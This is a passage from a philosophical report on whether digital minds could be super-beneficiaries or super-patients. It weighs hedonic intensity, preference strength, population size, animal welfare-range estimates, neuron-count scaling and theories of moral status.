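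This path requires hedonism, or at least a theory that gives pleasure a large role, and intensities of pleasure that can be compared between minds. Mathers doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between conscious individuals. On what he considers one of the best candidate solutions to the problem of comparing minds, every mind that can feel pleasure has the same maximum. The greatest pleasure of a digital mind would then be no better, moment for moment, than the greatest pleasure of a human.

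A commenter replied to Mathers that some comparisons should be possible. Engineers could copy a human brain and change it in small steps, each of which made the same experience more intense, perhaps by removing neurons that dampen it. We could then at least rank the experiences by intensity, though we might not know how much more intense the last was than the first. The commenter also challenged the idea that all minds have the same limits. Suppose one mind's worst pain is 20 times as intense as its best pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense. The two minds can't then have both equally intense best pleasures and equally intense worst pains. Mathers conceded that this probably refutes the simple version of his proposal. The case for super-beneficiaries has a problem too, because it needs a scale on which one mind's pleasure is many times another's, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

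### Preferences that are cheap, and preferences that are strong

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could make a mind well off by building it to want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. If a preference is just a state that explains how a system pursues its goals, such a mind need not be conscious.

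Many preference theorists would not count these desires. Some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a desire only if the subject endorses it, or if satisfying it brings joy or relieves stress. Shulman and Bostrom answer that designers could meet such conditions by giving digital minds familiar desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying them with few resources in virtual reality. This answers some theorists better than others, because a person who wants real achievements may not be content with virtual ones.

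A mind that is easy to satisfy does not necessarily have a claim on more resources. The mind that wants fourteen stars already has them, so it gains nothing from a sack of grain. A preference utilitarian might want to create a galaxy full of such minds, but once they existed they would need almost nothing more. Easily satisfied preferences can therefore help to make utilitronium without making a utility monster, which must have preferences that more resources would keep on satisfying.

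A digital mind could also have stronger preferences than ours, though it is unclear what that would mean. Decision theorists measure the strength of a preference by the gambles an agent would accept. If a man is indifferent between a guaranteed week by the sea and a coin toss between a month there and staying at home, then the week's value to him is halfway between that of staying at home and that of the month. We can assign home, the week and the month the values 0, 1 and 2, or equally well 0, 1,000 and 2,000, because he would make the same choices either way. This method lets us compare the strength of his preferences with one another, but not with anyone else's.

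To see why this matters, suppose that Ann and a robot have to divide the output of a power station.

| Outcome | Ann | Robot | Total | Robot, relabelled | Total, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets all the power | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They split it | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2,000 | 2,009 |
| The robot gets all the power | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With the original numbers, they should split the power. If we multiply the robot's numbers by 1,000, it should get all of it, even though the robot hasn't changed and would accept the same gambles.

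One remedy is to give every agent equal weight, for instance by counting each agent's best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. Then no mind can become a super-beneficiary merely by wanting things more. Shulman and Bostrom raise several objections. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a person. The method also ignores how desires feel, which we normally consider when judging how strong they are. Powerful agents may also see no reason to accept counting for no more than weak ones.

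The last objection is that the weights could be set by bargaining, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right". It also offers no guidance to someone who wants to help those who can't bargain. So they have good reasons to doubt each way of fixing the scale. But Mathers observes that they never really argue that a digital mind could have stronger preferences than a human. This path is the weakest, since it isn't clear what would make the claim true.

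### Superhuman friends and scholars

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also have far more of the goods listed by objective list theories of well-being than humans do. A machine could understand more than any human scholar. It could start life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right, while every human adult has done wrong. It could also have more, deeper and longer-lasting friendships.

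Shulman and Bostrom are more specific about achievement. On a theory by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, achievements are more valuable when they result from complex plans, with goals that divide into several levels of subgoals. A digital mind that never lost concentration could carry out plans far more intricate than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about theories on which a good life means flourishing as the kind of being one is. A digital mind could presumably flourish as well as a human does, but it is harder to say what flourishing a thousand times as much would be.

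Mathers asks whether a mind designed to excel at one good would have much of the others. A tireless mathematician, for example, might have no friends. This is a serious worry if a good life needs balance, but a designer who thought so could aim for balance.

A larger problem is that these examples mostly concern capacity, whereas a super-beneficiary is supposed to gain more than humans do from the same resources. A machine that understands all of physics might need as much electricity as a city, which might instead support a million modest scholars. The better arrangement depends on how much each further discovery adds to a life, which objective list theorists rarely quantify.

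### One mind or many

The remaining path is reproduction. A program can reproduce by copying itself, and the copy is already an adult. Ten digital minds that doubled in number every month would pass ten billion in two and a half years, if there were enough hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep making hardware as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. Competition could then push wages down to what a digital mind needs to survive, which might be less than a human needs. Companies might also delete old minds as soon as better ones became available. Many minds that could have lived for centuries would then die young, which would give them a particularly strong claim to help if dying young is bad.

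Mathers objects that large numbers of digital minds aren't a path to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom defined a super-beneficiary as a being that is better than humans at turning resources into welfare. Having more digital minds doesn't make them better at this, either individually or as a group.

Suppose that eight billion humans each use 10 units of resources a year and have a welfare of 10, while 80 billion digital minds each use 10 units but have a welfare of only 5. The digital minds have 400 billion units of welfare in total, compared with the humans' 80 billion. But they get half as much welfare from each unit of resources, so a total utilitarian deciding which kind of being to create more of would choose humans.

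Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put reproduction in the wrong part of their paper. In their abstract, they do distinguish strong claims that come from the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from those that come from exceptional individuals. But in their introduction, they count population size among the ways digital minds could gain more from each unit of resources, so the problem is not limited to where they put one subsection. Copying may save resources in one respect, because a human parent has to feed and educate a child for many years before there is another adult. But the objection is correct that a larger population does not by itself show that digital minds gain more from each unit of resources.

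The distinction affects how troubling the conclusion is. According to Chappell, Nozick's case bothers people because one individual outweighs everyone else. If billions of digital minds, each much like a human, need the same resources as a few million people, no single mind outweighs the rest. Most of us already think that a rescuer should save the larger group when each person has as much to lose. Humans might still resist, but they would be a minority defending a privilege rather than victims of a utility monster.

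Relying on large numbers of digital minds is also less speculative than most of the other paths, because it doesn't require superhuman bliss or desires stronger than any known. It does depend on whether identical copies count separately, though this matters less if the copies soon go on to have different lives.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many paths makes their conclusion more secure, because only one has to work. If eight independent paths each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 83%. But the paths share some premises. Nearly all of them require digital minds to be conscious, and any claim of superhuman welfare requires a way to compare very different minds. If the shared premises had only a 50% chance of being true, the figure would fall to about 42%, and adding more paths that rely on them could not raise it above 50%.

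### A survey of experts

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists to forecast which kinds of digital minds there will be. The respondents, surveyed in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. One question was how much of the total welfare of digital minds, ten years after the first one appears, will come from those with more than 1,000 times a typical human's welfare capacity.

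The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean well above the median.

Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning, created by 2040 at the latest. Their answers cover only computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly the welfare capacity of a human, and so exclude any large population of simpler minds.

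The sceptics thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs. They also saw little commercial reason to build such minds, since many smaller systems would be cheaper, easier to manage and more productive. Some expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power, so that a much more intelligent mind might make finer distinctions without feeling much more. Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare capacity" means anything.

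Respondents on the other side argued that a digital mind's welfare has no obvious upper limit, and that fast hardware could give it ordinary pleasures at a very high rate. Humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Some respondents thought that utilitarians might build such minds deliberately. Another argument was that super-beneficiaries will account for either almost none or almost all welfare, because a few of them could outweigh everyone else.

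This last argument makes the answers harder to interpret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that super-beneficiaries will exist by then and provide nearly all the welfare, and a 90% chance that there will be none. Their most likely share of welfare is 0%, but their average share over both possibilities is about 10%. A respondent with this view could reasonably have given either number.

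The survey is also weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than it first appears, because Caviola and Saad defined super-beneficiaries by capacity, not efficiency. A digital mind with human abilities that runs at human speed on a hundredth of a human's resources would fall far below their threshold. Respondents could therefore expect billions of these efficient minds and still answer 0%. Many did expect large numbers. By the median estimates, the collective welfare capacity of digital minds could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. In Mathers's terms, respondents were much more confident that digital minds would collectively outweigh humans than that any single one would.

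The sample wasn't representative. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and organisations concerned with AI, and they think they probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Some people also skipped questions, so 52 answered the one on whether digital minds' lives would be good overall, and 47 answered the one on welfare before deployment. It isn't obvious how the selection affected answers to the super-beneficiary question, since someone can take digital minds very seriously and still expect them to be much like us. The written reasons are probably more useful than the exact percentages.

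### How many digital minds there might be

Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities concludes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026) that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that covers several orders of magnitude.

Shiller reached these figures in two ways. He estimated how many people would adopt digital minds for each possible use, such as virtual friends, therapists, game characters and office workers. He also projected how much computing power would be available and what share of it might go to digital minds. The comparison suggests that demand will limit the numbers more than hardware will. In the median case, most of the minds are consumer software companions and assistants, and few are robots. The highest totals come from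 less likely scenarios in which people run enormous simulations or replace office workers on a large scale.

Shiller's estimates count systems by observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in a complex environment. A system needs only some of these traits to be counted, and it doesn't have to be conscious. Caviola and Saad's respondents were forecasting conscious minds with at least human capacity, so we can't simply combine the two sets of figures.

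Even if all of Shiller's minds were conscious, many would be switched off most of the time. He assumes that a virtual friend runs for about six hours a week. A billion such friends would be active for about as many hours as 54 million people who are awake for sixteen hours a day. If the friends thought at human speed, their claim to resources might be closer to that of 54 million people than to that of a billion.

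Shiller also counts the minds that users seem to meet rather than the hardware that runs them. One model on one cluster of chips might talk to users as a hundred different friends, and he would count a hundred. To add up their welfare, someone would have to know whether those conversations involve a hundred subjects, one, or none.

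## Whether large minds hold more welfare than many small ones

Shulman and Bostrom think size is another way digital minds could gain more from resources than humans do. A computer might run a mind as simple as an insect's, or one that does more computation than all living humans put together. The larger mind takes more resources to build and presumably matters more. They ask whether a mind's importance grows faster or slower than the resources needed to build it.

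If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, the best use of a fixed supply is to make vast numbers of tiny minds. Insects may then already have far more capacity for welfare in total than humans do, and the simplest digital minds that can feel anything would take priority over both. If welfare grows faster, it is better to make a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship had a threshold or kink near human size, which would be a surprising coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom allow that it might be less surprising on theories that define well-being in terms of human experience or human nature.

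They add that even if a human brain were the ideal size, it would probably not have the ideal structure. A designer could leave out the large part of our cortex that processes detailed visual information, since people who are totally blind seem to be just as aware as people with perfect eyesight.

### Working through the argument

A simple formula for this is W = k·Cᵃ, where W is the welfare of one mind at its best, C is the amount of resources it uses, k sets the units, and a determines how fast welfare grows with resources. A resource budget B supports B/C minds, so the total welfare is (B/C) × k·Cᵃ, or k·B·Cᵃ⁻¹. If a is less than 1, this total rises as the minds get smaller. In the table, C = 1 and W = 1 for a human, and B = 10,000.

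| Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total if a = 0.5 | Total if a = 1 | Total if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 (human) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The human row never has the highest total by itself. When a is exactly 1, size makes no difference and all the rows tie.

Even when a is 0.5, the single giant has a hundred times the welfare of a human, so it should be rescued first, although creating it would be wasteful. The same is true of the Titan described earlier.

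The formula is least plausible for very small minds, because it allows a mind to run on almost no resources. Suppose a is 0.5 but minds that use less than 0.01 units of resources feel nothing. The best plan is then to build a million minds that use exactly 0.01 units each, for a total welfare of 100,000. Human-sized minds would be best only if the threshold were near human size.

Fixed overhead also favours larger minds. Every mind might need some amount F of resources, for such things as power supply and basic memory, before any go towards its welfare. If C now stands for the resources used beyond F, welfare per unit of total resources is highest when C = aF/(1 − a), so that overhead takes up a share 1 − a of the total. The earlier rule of 1 + x² units of energy for a pleasure of intensity x is the case where a = 0.5 and F = 1, so the best mind uses half its energy on overhead. Humans would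 be the best size only if our overhead were exactly the right share of the resources we use, which would still be a coincidence.

The value of a could also vary with a mind's size. It could be above 1 for small minds, because a few extra parts make a big difference to them, and below 1 for large ones. The best size would then be the one that produced the most welfare per unit of resources.

### Estimating how well animals can fare

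Animals' minds are the only minds of different sizes that anyone can compare. Rethink Priorities spent much of 2021 and 2022 estimating "welfare ranges" for 11 farmed species, as fractions of the human range. A welfare range is what this report calls welfare capacity, but Rethink Priorities uses "capacity for welfare" to mean the range multiplied by lifespan. By that definition, an animal with half our range and a ten-year life has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives to eighty.

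The purpose was to compare spending on animals with spending on people. If human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5, a reform that raises a chicken's welfare from −2.5 to −1.25 for a year gains 1.25 units. That is 2.5% of the 50-unit difference between a human's year in full health and a year at the neutral point.

The estimates assume hedonism, so a species' range depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. Nobody can observe this directly, and Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* makes the same point about that group's own estimates of animal suffering, in which scaling between species is optional. Rethink Priorities looked for indirect signs. It started from theories of what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as marking things as good or bad, putting different options on a common scale, or helping it learn. It then listed traits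 that might indicate how richly an animal does these things, including reversal learning, which is the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another.

According to *The Welfare Range Table*, a team that included philosophers, comparative psychologists, fish welfare researchers and entomologists checked the scientific literature for over 90 such traits. Rethink Priorities fed the results into several models and ran simulations to get a spread of possible welfare ranges for each species.

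Rethink Priorities then adjusted its estimates to give some weight to the possibility that some animals experience more in each second than humans do, because they can see a light flickering at speeds where humans see a steady glow. This is partly why a few of the upper estimates are higher than the human value of 1. Rethink Priorities also multiplied each range by the probability that the species can feel anything at all.

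| Species | Median estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A commenter on *What is a welfare range?* compared the median welfare ranges with each species' daily calorie use. A bee needs about 0.03 kilocalories a day and a human about 2,250. Per calorie, the bee has nearly 4,900 times as much welfare range as the human, a shrimp 84 times as much, a chicken 2.5 times as much, and a pig slightly less than half as much. A line drawn from bees to humans gives an exponent *a* of only about 0.24, which strongly favours tiny minds.

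However, welfare ranges are less useful for deciding which minds to create, because they include the worst states as well as the best. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal whose welfare can fall to −9 but rise only to 1, which has the same range as an animal whose welfare goes from −5 to 5. If bees are like the first animal, a field of perfectly happy bees would contain much less welfare than one would expect from their range.

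### How much the estimates can bear

The low value of a may come partly from the method. Rethink Priorities mostly recorded each trait as present or absent. If a model gives an animal one point per trait, an animal with nine traits out of ninety gets a tenth of the maximum, and an animal with only one still gets more than a hundredth. Even if some creature's pains were a million times weaker than ours, a count like this couldn't show it.

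Rethink Priorities accepts that the traits are coarse. The results could change a lot if reversal learning came in ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, or if having a concept of oneself mattered ten times as much as caring for one's young. But Rethink Priorities didn't want to assume differences that it had no evidence for. This policy is reasonable for a charity that has to make decisions now, but it is less helpful for working out *a*, because it makes a lack of evidence for differences look much like evidence that the differences are small.

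Scientists also rarely publish findings that an animal lacks a trait, so critics suspect that the estimates are too high. Rethink Priorities replies that it counted missing data against the animals and that animals have often turned out to be more capable than people expected. It thinks discounting the estimates by 25% to 50% might make sense, but not by 90%.

Rethink Priorities estimated a larger welfare range for bees than for salmon. It finds this implausible, but left the numbers alone because it knew of no principled way to change them. In the 2024 book based on the project, the figure for shrimp is 0.27, almost nine times the earlier median, although the book's editor, Bob Fischer, says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is the same. Fischer stands by the more modest claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than human ones.

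For maximising expected welfare, the means matter too, and they are often much higher than the medians. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document behind the project, gives shrimp a median welfare range of 0.029 but a mean of 0.19, because there is a small chance that their range is about as large as ours.

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the choice of welfare theory probably changes the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most views. People who reject hedonism might expect a much larger change, since shrimp don't have friendships or careers. The paper's argument is plausible for someone who thinks that a life of torture is terrible however much knowledge it contains, but less plausible for someone who is deciding which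 lives to create rather than which suffering to relieve, and who thinks that knowledge and love make up nearly all of what is good about the best lives.

### Counting neurons

Neuron counts seem to offer a simpler measure. Brains produce feelings, neurons do most of the processing in brains, and scientists can count them. The measure also doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested bees for a particular skill, and it can capture very large differences. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion. How much this difference matters depends on the power of neuron count to which capacity for welfare is proportional.

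| How the welfare range depends on neurons | One bee (human = 1) | Bees equal to one human |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number (a = 0.5) | 0.0034 | 290 |
| In proportion (a = 1) | 0.000012 | 86,000 |
| Square of the number (a = 2) | 0.00000000014 | 7.4 billion |
| Rethink Priorities' median | 0.071 | 14 |

Rethink Priorities' figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.23. The organization gives neuron counts some weight but thinks they are a poor guide by themselves.

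There are good reasons to doubt that neuron counts measure capacity for welfare. About four-fifths of our neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and the few people born without one still feel pleasure and pain. Similarly, losing the neurons that process sight doesn't seem to make anyone's headaches milder. One could count only the neurons involved in pleasure and pain, but nobody knows exactly which those are in humans, let alone in bees. Even with a perfect count, we wouldn't know the exponent that relates neurons to welfare, so two people who agreed on every neuron count could still disagree about whether a human is worth 290 bees or 7.4 billion.

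One way to defend an exponent of 1 is to suppose that a large brain contains many conscious subjects, whose number grows with its neuron count. Rethink Priorities calls this the "conscious subsystems hypothesis" and left it out of its calculations as too controversial. If it were true, a human brain would itself consist of many small minds, so the choice between one large mind and many small ones would partly disappear.

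### How far intensity varies within humans

All these estimates set the human range at 1, but it is unclear how wide that range is. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argues that it is far wider than most people think. He believes that the usual scales from 0 to 10 are logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the intensity of a feeling instead of adding a fixed amount. If each step made a pain two-thirds stronger, a pain of 10 would be about a hundred times as intense as a pain of 1.

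Gómez-Emilsson starts from Weber's law, the finding that people notice relative differences, not absolute ones. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. This could be because the senses compress strong signals before we experience them, or because the experiences really do become much stronger while our ability to tell them apart gets worse in proportion. He thinks the second explanation is much closer to the truth for pleasure and pain, but Weber's law is compatible with both.

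Gómez-Emilsson also cites the sting index of the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. Schmidt said that each number was worth about ten of the one below, so that ten honeybee stings (a 2) equalled one harvester ant sting (a 3). This is a casual remark by one man, and it compares numbers of stings, not intensities of pain. A person might prefer ten mild headaches to one migraine without thinking the migraine exactly ten times as intense. Gómez-Emilsson also asked people who had taken the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT about their experiences. They usually told him that a strong dose gave them at least a hundred times as much consciousness as normal, though he admits there are many reasons to be sceptical of these reports.

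The institute also ran a pilot survey through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants named their three best and three worst experiences, ranked and rated them, and estimated how their intensities compared. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy later reported on 97 adults in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). More than half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

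If intensities were spread evenly between 0 and 10, someone with a hundred memorable pains would typically find the worst only about 1% more intense than the next. A gap of 100% suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, just as a few people are far richer than almost everyone else.

But the survey is weak evidence about how far beyond they are. The sample was small and didn't represent the general population, and the researchers had to filter out answers from bots. Participants compared memories, often of events years apart. Someone who says a divorce was twice as bad as a broken leg may be thinking of how long it lasted or what it meant, and "ten times worse" is often a figure of speech. The rankings were also erratic because so few people reported any one kind of event. Sexual assault, for example, ranked level with the death of an aunt. Nobody has shown that people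 can judge such ratios, even for their own feelings.

A brain is the same size during a mild itch and a cluster headache, and it uses a similar amount of energy in both. If the headache is even roughly a hundred times as intense, that difference would have almost nothing to do with brain size. Someone designing happy minds might then increase welfare more by finding the right mental state than by making the minds larger or smaller.

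Rare, extreme experiences could also change the comparison with animals, though the direction is unclear. Rethink Priorities defines the "best" human state as the average welfare of an average person in full health, which leaves out rare ecstasies. If only humans can reach such extremes, its method understates the gap between human and animal welfare. The method doesn't have this problem if animals reach the same extremes, for example if a burning pig feels something as extreme as a burning person does.

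### The repugnant and rebugnant conclusions

If small minds produce more welfare in total, a total utilitarian should sometimes prefer them to people. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) named this result after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Sebo explains Parfit's conclusion in a series of small steps, starting with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Most of us would rather have two million people with 999,999 units each, since each person has almost as much pleasure and there are twice as many people. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better again. If we keep going, we end up with a population so large that it has the most pleasure in total, although each person has only one unit.

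By that point the population size has about 300,000 digits, so no real universe could contain it. Sebo's version doesn't need such large numbers. He asks us to compare a small human population with high average welfare to a large population of ants with very little welfare each. If the ants would feel more pleasure in total, classical utilitarianism implies that we should create the ant population, other things being equal.

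A commonly quoted estimate is that ten quintillion insects are alive at any time, which is more than a billion for every human. If each had the welfare range of a bee, insects would have more total capacity for welfare than humanity unless welfare range scaled with neuron count raised to a power above about 1.8. Most insects have smaller brains than bees, but with an exponent of 1, insects would still be well ahead. But insects could have more capacity for welfare and still have bad lives. Many die soon after they hatch, and if their lives contain more pain than pleasure, a utilitarian should want fewer of them.

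The two conclusions may also bother people for different reasons. Parfit's drab people miss out on most of what a human life can offer, whereas a contented ant might be living about as well as an ant can. The ants should bother someone less if they dislike the Repugnant Conclusion for its wasted potential, but more if they dislike it because music and love would disappear.

The usual ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion work badly here. If we judged populations by their average welfare, adding a happy ant to the world would make it worse, and a universe with one ecstatic large mind would be better than one with a trillion flourishing people. We could instead subtract a fixed amount from everyone's welfare before adding it up, so that only lives above that amount improve the total. If the amount were 1 unit, an ant with 0.01 units of pleasure would count as −0.99, and a billion such ants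 would lower the total by 990 million units. A person-affecting view removes any duty to create ants, but not the claims of insects that already exist.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory. He argues that our discomfort with it isn't very good evidence against it, because we are bad at grasping large numbers and have an interest in believing that humans come first. He expects the practical consequences to be milder for now, because we know little about how to help insects, and what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings there are in the long run and how good their lives are. He concedes that this may replace one surprising conclusion with another, since humans would then get priority mainly for the sake of the many other beings in the distant future.

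Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider such arguments in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025). They agree that certain ethical principles, if correct, imply that humanity deserves a radically lower priority. Someone might accept that implication or find it absurd enough to reject the principles.

Sebo also describes a "Pascal's bugging", in which we should favour huge populations of tiny creatures even though they probably feel nothing. Under the formula, if a is 0.23, each tenfold reduction in size gives ten times as many minds, each with 59% as much welfare, so the total rises by a factor of 5.9. Smaller minds therefore have the higher expected total unless each reduction also makes sentience at least 5.9 times less likely. The project's technical document gives ants a 30% chance of being sentient and the roundworm *C. elegans* about 7%, which is roughly four times lower.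 But the worm has 302 neurons and an ant roughly 250,000, so the worm's chance would have to be about 180 times lower for ants to have the higher expected total.

Concluding that worms matter most would be unwise, because people who assign probabilities to such questions rarely go as low as one in a million, even when they might have no reason to stop at 7%. Counts of traits have the same problem, since they also make it hard for a tiny creature to get a very low number.

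### Minds larger than ours

We could extend the line from bees to humans upwards, to larger minds. At an exponent of 0.23, a mind with a million times as many neurons as a human would have about 24 times our welfare range. To pass the threshold of 1,000 human capacities that Caviola and Saad used, a mind would need roughly ten trillion times as many neurons as a human. That would support their respondents' doubts about such minds. At an exponent of 1, a thousand times as many would be enough.

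Neither figure deserves much confidence. The welfare range estimates use only traits that humans are known to have or that bear on abilities we share with other animals, so a mind with all of these traits would not score higher for also having traits that no animal has. The largest animals don't help much either. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all the extra ones are in its cerebellum, and elephants weren't among the 11 species.

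Evolution may also explain why intensity seems to change so little with size. Pain only has to outweigh an animal's other motives, whether the animal is a bee or a human, and a larger brain doesn't obviously need stronger pain for this. If that is why *a* is low among animals, we can infer little from it about minds designed to feel as much as possible.

Shulman and Bostrom consider whether the intensity of a feeling could have an upper limit, reached when the feeling takes up all of a mind's attention. They think a larger and "more conscious" mind might still contain more of that feeling, much as Trammell thinks one experience can be bigger than another. No animal study has tested this, and it is hard to see how one could, since a bee and a human both completely absorbed in pain might behave in much the same way.

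The effect of extra resources on welfare also depends on what they are used for. In animals, larger brains mostly provide better senses, finer control of larger bodies, and more learning and planning. Using extra resources to sharpen a mind's eyesight might add nothing to its welfare, while using them to expand whatever produces its pleasure might add a great deal. There may therefore be no single value of a for all minds, and the value for animals comes from brains that grew for reasons other than increasing welfare.

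## Whether any being could have a higher moral status than a person

If a bee and a human felt exactly the same pain, they would have equally strong interests in ending it, even if their welfare ranges differed. Most people would still help the human first. This preference may be a bias, or the human's pain may matter more because of who feels it. If the importance of a pain can depend on who feels it, there might be beings whose pain matters more than ours.

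### Status as a multiplier

Unitarians hold that equal interests count equally, no matter who has them. Kagan defends a hierarchical view in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018) and develops it in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He argues that animals count morally but have a lower status than people. As Shulman and Bostrom describe the view, a being's status depends on its psychological attributes and potentials, and multiplies the weight of each of its interests. They call a being with a higher status than a human a "super-patient".

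Suppose Nora is an ordinary person with a moral status of 1, and Uriel is a super-patient with a status of 4. Each has a headache, and there is only enough medicine for one of them.

| Case | Pain on Nora's side | Uriel's pain | Nora's side, weighted | Uriel's, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal headaches | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Uriel's is mild | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Five people like Nora | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

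A unitarian would toss a coin in the first case, while Kagan's method implies that Uriel should get the medicine. A unitarian could also favour Uriel if he were in more pain, or if his headache would last longer or keep him from more important work, because any of these would give him a stronger interest or give other people a stake in his recovery. None of these is true in this case. The other two cases show that a super-patient doesn't always come first.

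A unitarian can agree that we should save a person from a fire before a dog, because the person probably loses more by dying. This common defence of hierarchy therefore doesn't count against unitarianism, and Kagan offers another, about fair shares. Many people think that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. Suppose a typical person has a welfare of 50 and a typical mouse has a welfare of 1. If mice and people have the same status, mice have by far the stronger claim to our help, and we should spend most of what we have on them. Kagan thinks this is absurd, and that the best explanation is that mice's lower status gives them weaker claims.

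A unitarian could try to avoid the result by measuring each being's welfare against the most it could have. A mouse at 1 out of a possible 2 would then be level with a person at 50 out of 100. But a person at 15 whose brain injury limits them to a maximum of 20 would count as better off than the person at 50. Kagan argues that every such revision either has implausible results for people or is itself a form of hierarchy.

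Classical utilitarians can ignore the argument, since they give no extra weight to the worse off. It also seems less compelling from the mouse's position. If beings with a welfare of 5,000 could easily raise ours from 50 to 500, then under hierarchy they might be able to say that our claims were weak. People who are sure we owe mice little may be less sure that those beings would be right. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl reject Kagan's case, partly because they disagree with him about what ultimately gives a being moral standing.

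### From people to super-patients

Suppose Kagan is right that people have a higher status than mice because they are better at such things as planning, reasoning and understanding themselves. These capacities come in degrees, and nothing suggests that humans have as much of them as any being could. A being that exceeded us in them as far as we exceed mice should then have a higher status than ours. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue more generally in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that, unless what we value is humanity itself, whatever we do value would be "rare stuff indeed" if no possible AI could have more of it than we do.

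Some superhuman abilities seem irrelevant to moral status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone whose only enhancement is running at 100 miles per hour, which seems no reason to give them a different moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly. Whether a body is made of silicon or flesh would then matter only through its effects on how a being thinks, feels and relates to others.

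The capacities this argument relies on also vary between people. If status rose smoothly with the ability to plan, the same toothache would matter more in a good planner than in a poor one, which almost nobody accepts. Severe cognitive disability is a harder case, because some humans have roughly the same psychological capacities as some animals. According to Bostrom and Shulman, Kagan gives such humans a higher status than those animals because the process that created these humans could easily have created someone with typical abilities. But it is odd for someone's pain to matter more because of abilities they might have had.

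Someone who believes in a hierarchy of moral status can accommodate ordinary differences in ability between people by holding that status rises in steps. All people within a wide range of ability then have the same status. This leaves open whether there is another step above the human range.

### The threshold reply

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. He was responding to the fear that people who might use genetic or cybernetic technology to improve their minds would become "post-persons", with a higher status than "mere persons". For Buchanan, a person is roughly a being that can reason about what to do, be held accountable, and hold others accountable. He treats this as a threshold, so further improvements make a being a more capable person but don't raise its moral status.

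When a being can understand reasons, we can argue with it, make agreements with it and blame it for breaking them. We also owe it an explanation before we force it to do anything. None of this makes sense with a mouse, so accountability changes a whole set of relationships. It is hard to see how an ability to follow longer arguments or keep promises more reliably would make a comparable change.

An obvious objection is that humans drew the line between persons and other beings, and put it just below themselves. A species with much better judgement might notice that we favour our friends while claiming to be impartial, and that we soon break our resolutions. It could draw a second line between beings that are reliably accountable and those that are only sometimes accountable, and place us in the lower group. Its members might find this line as natural as we find ours.

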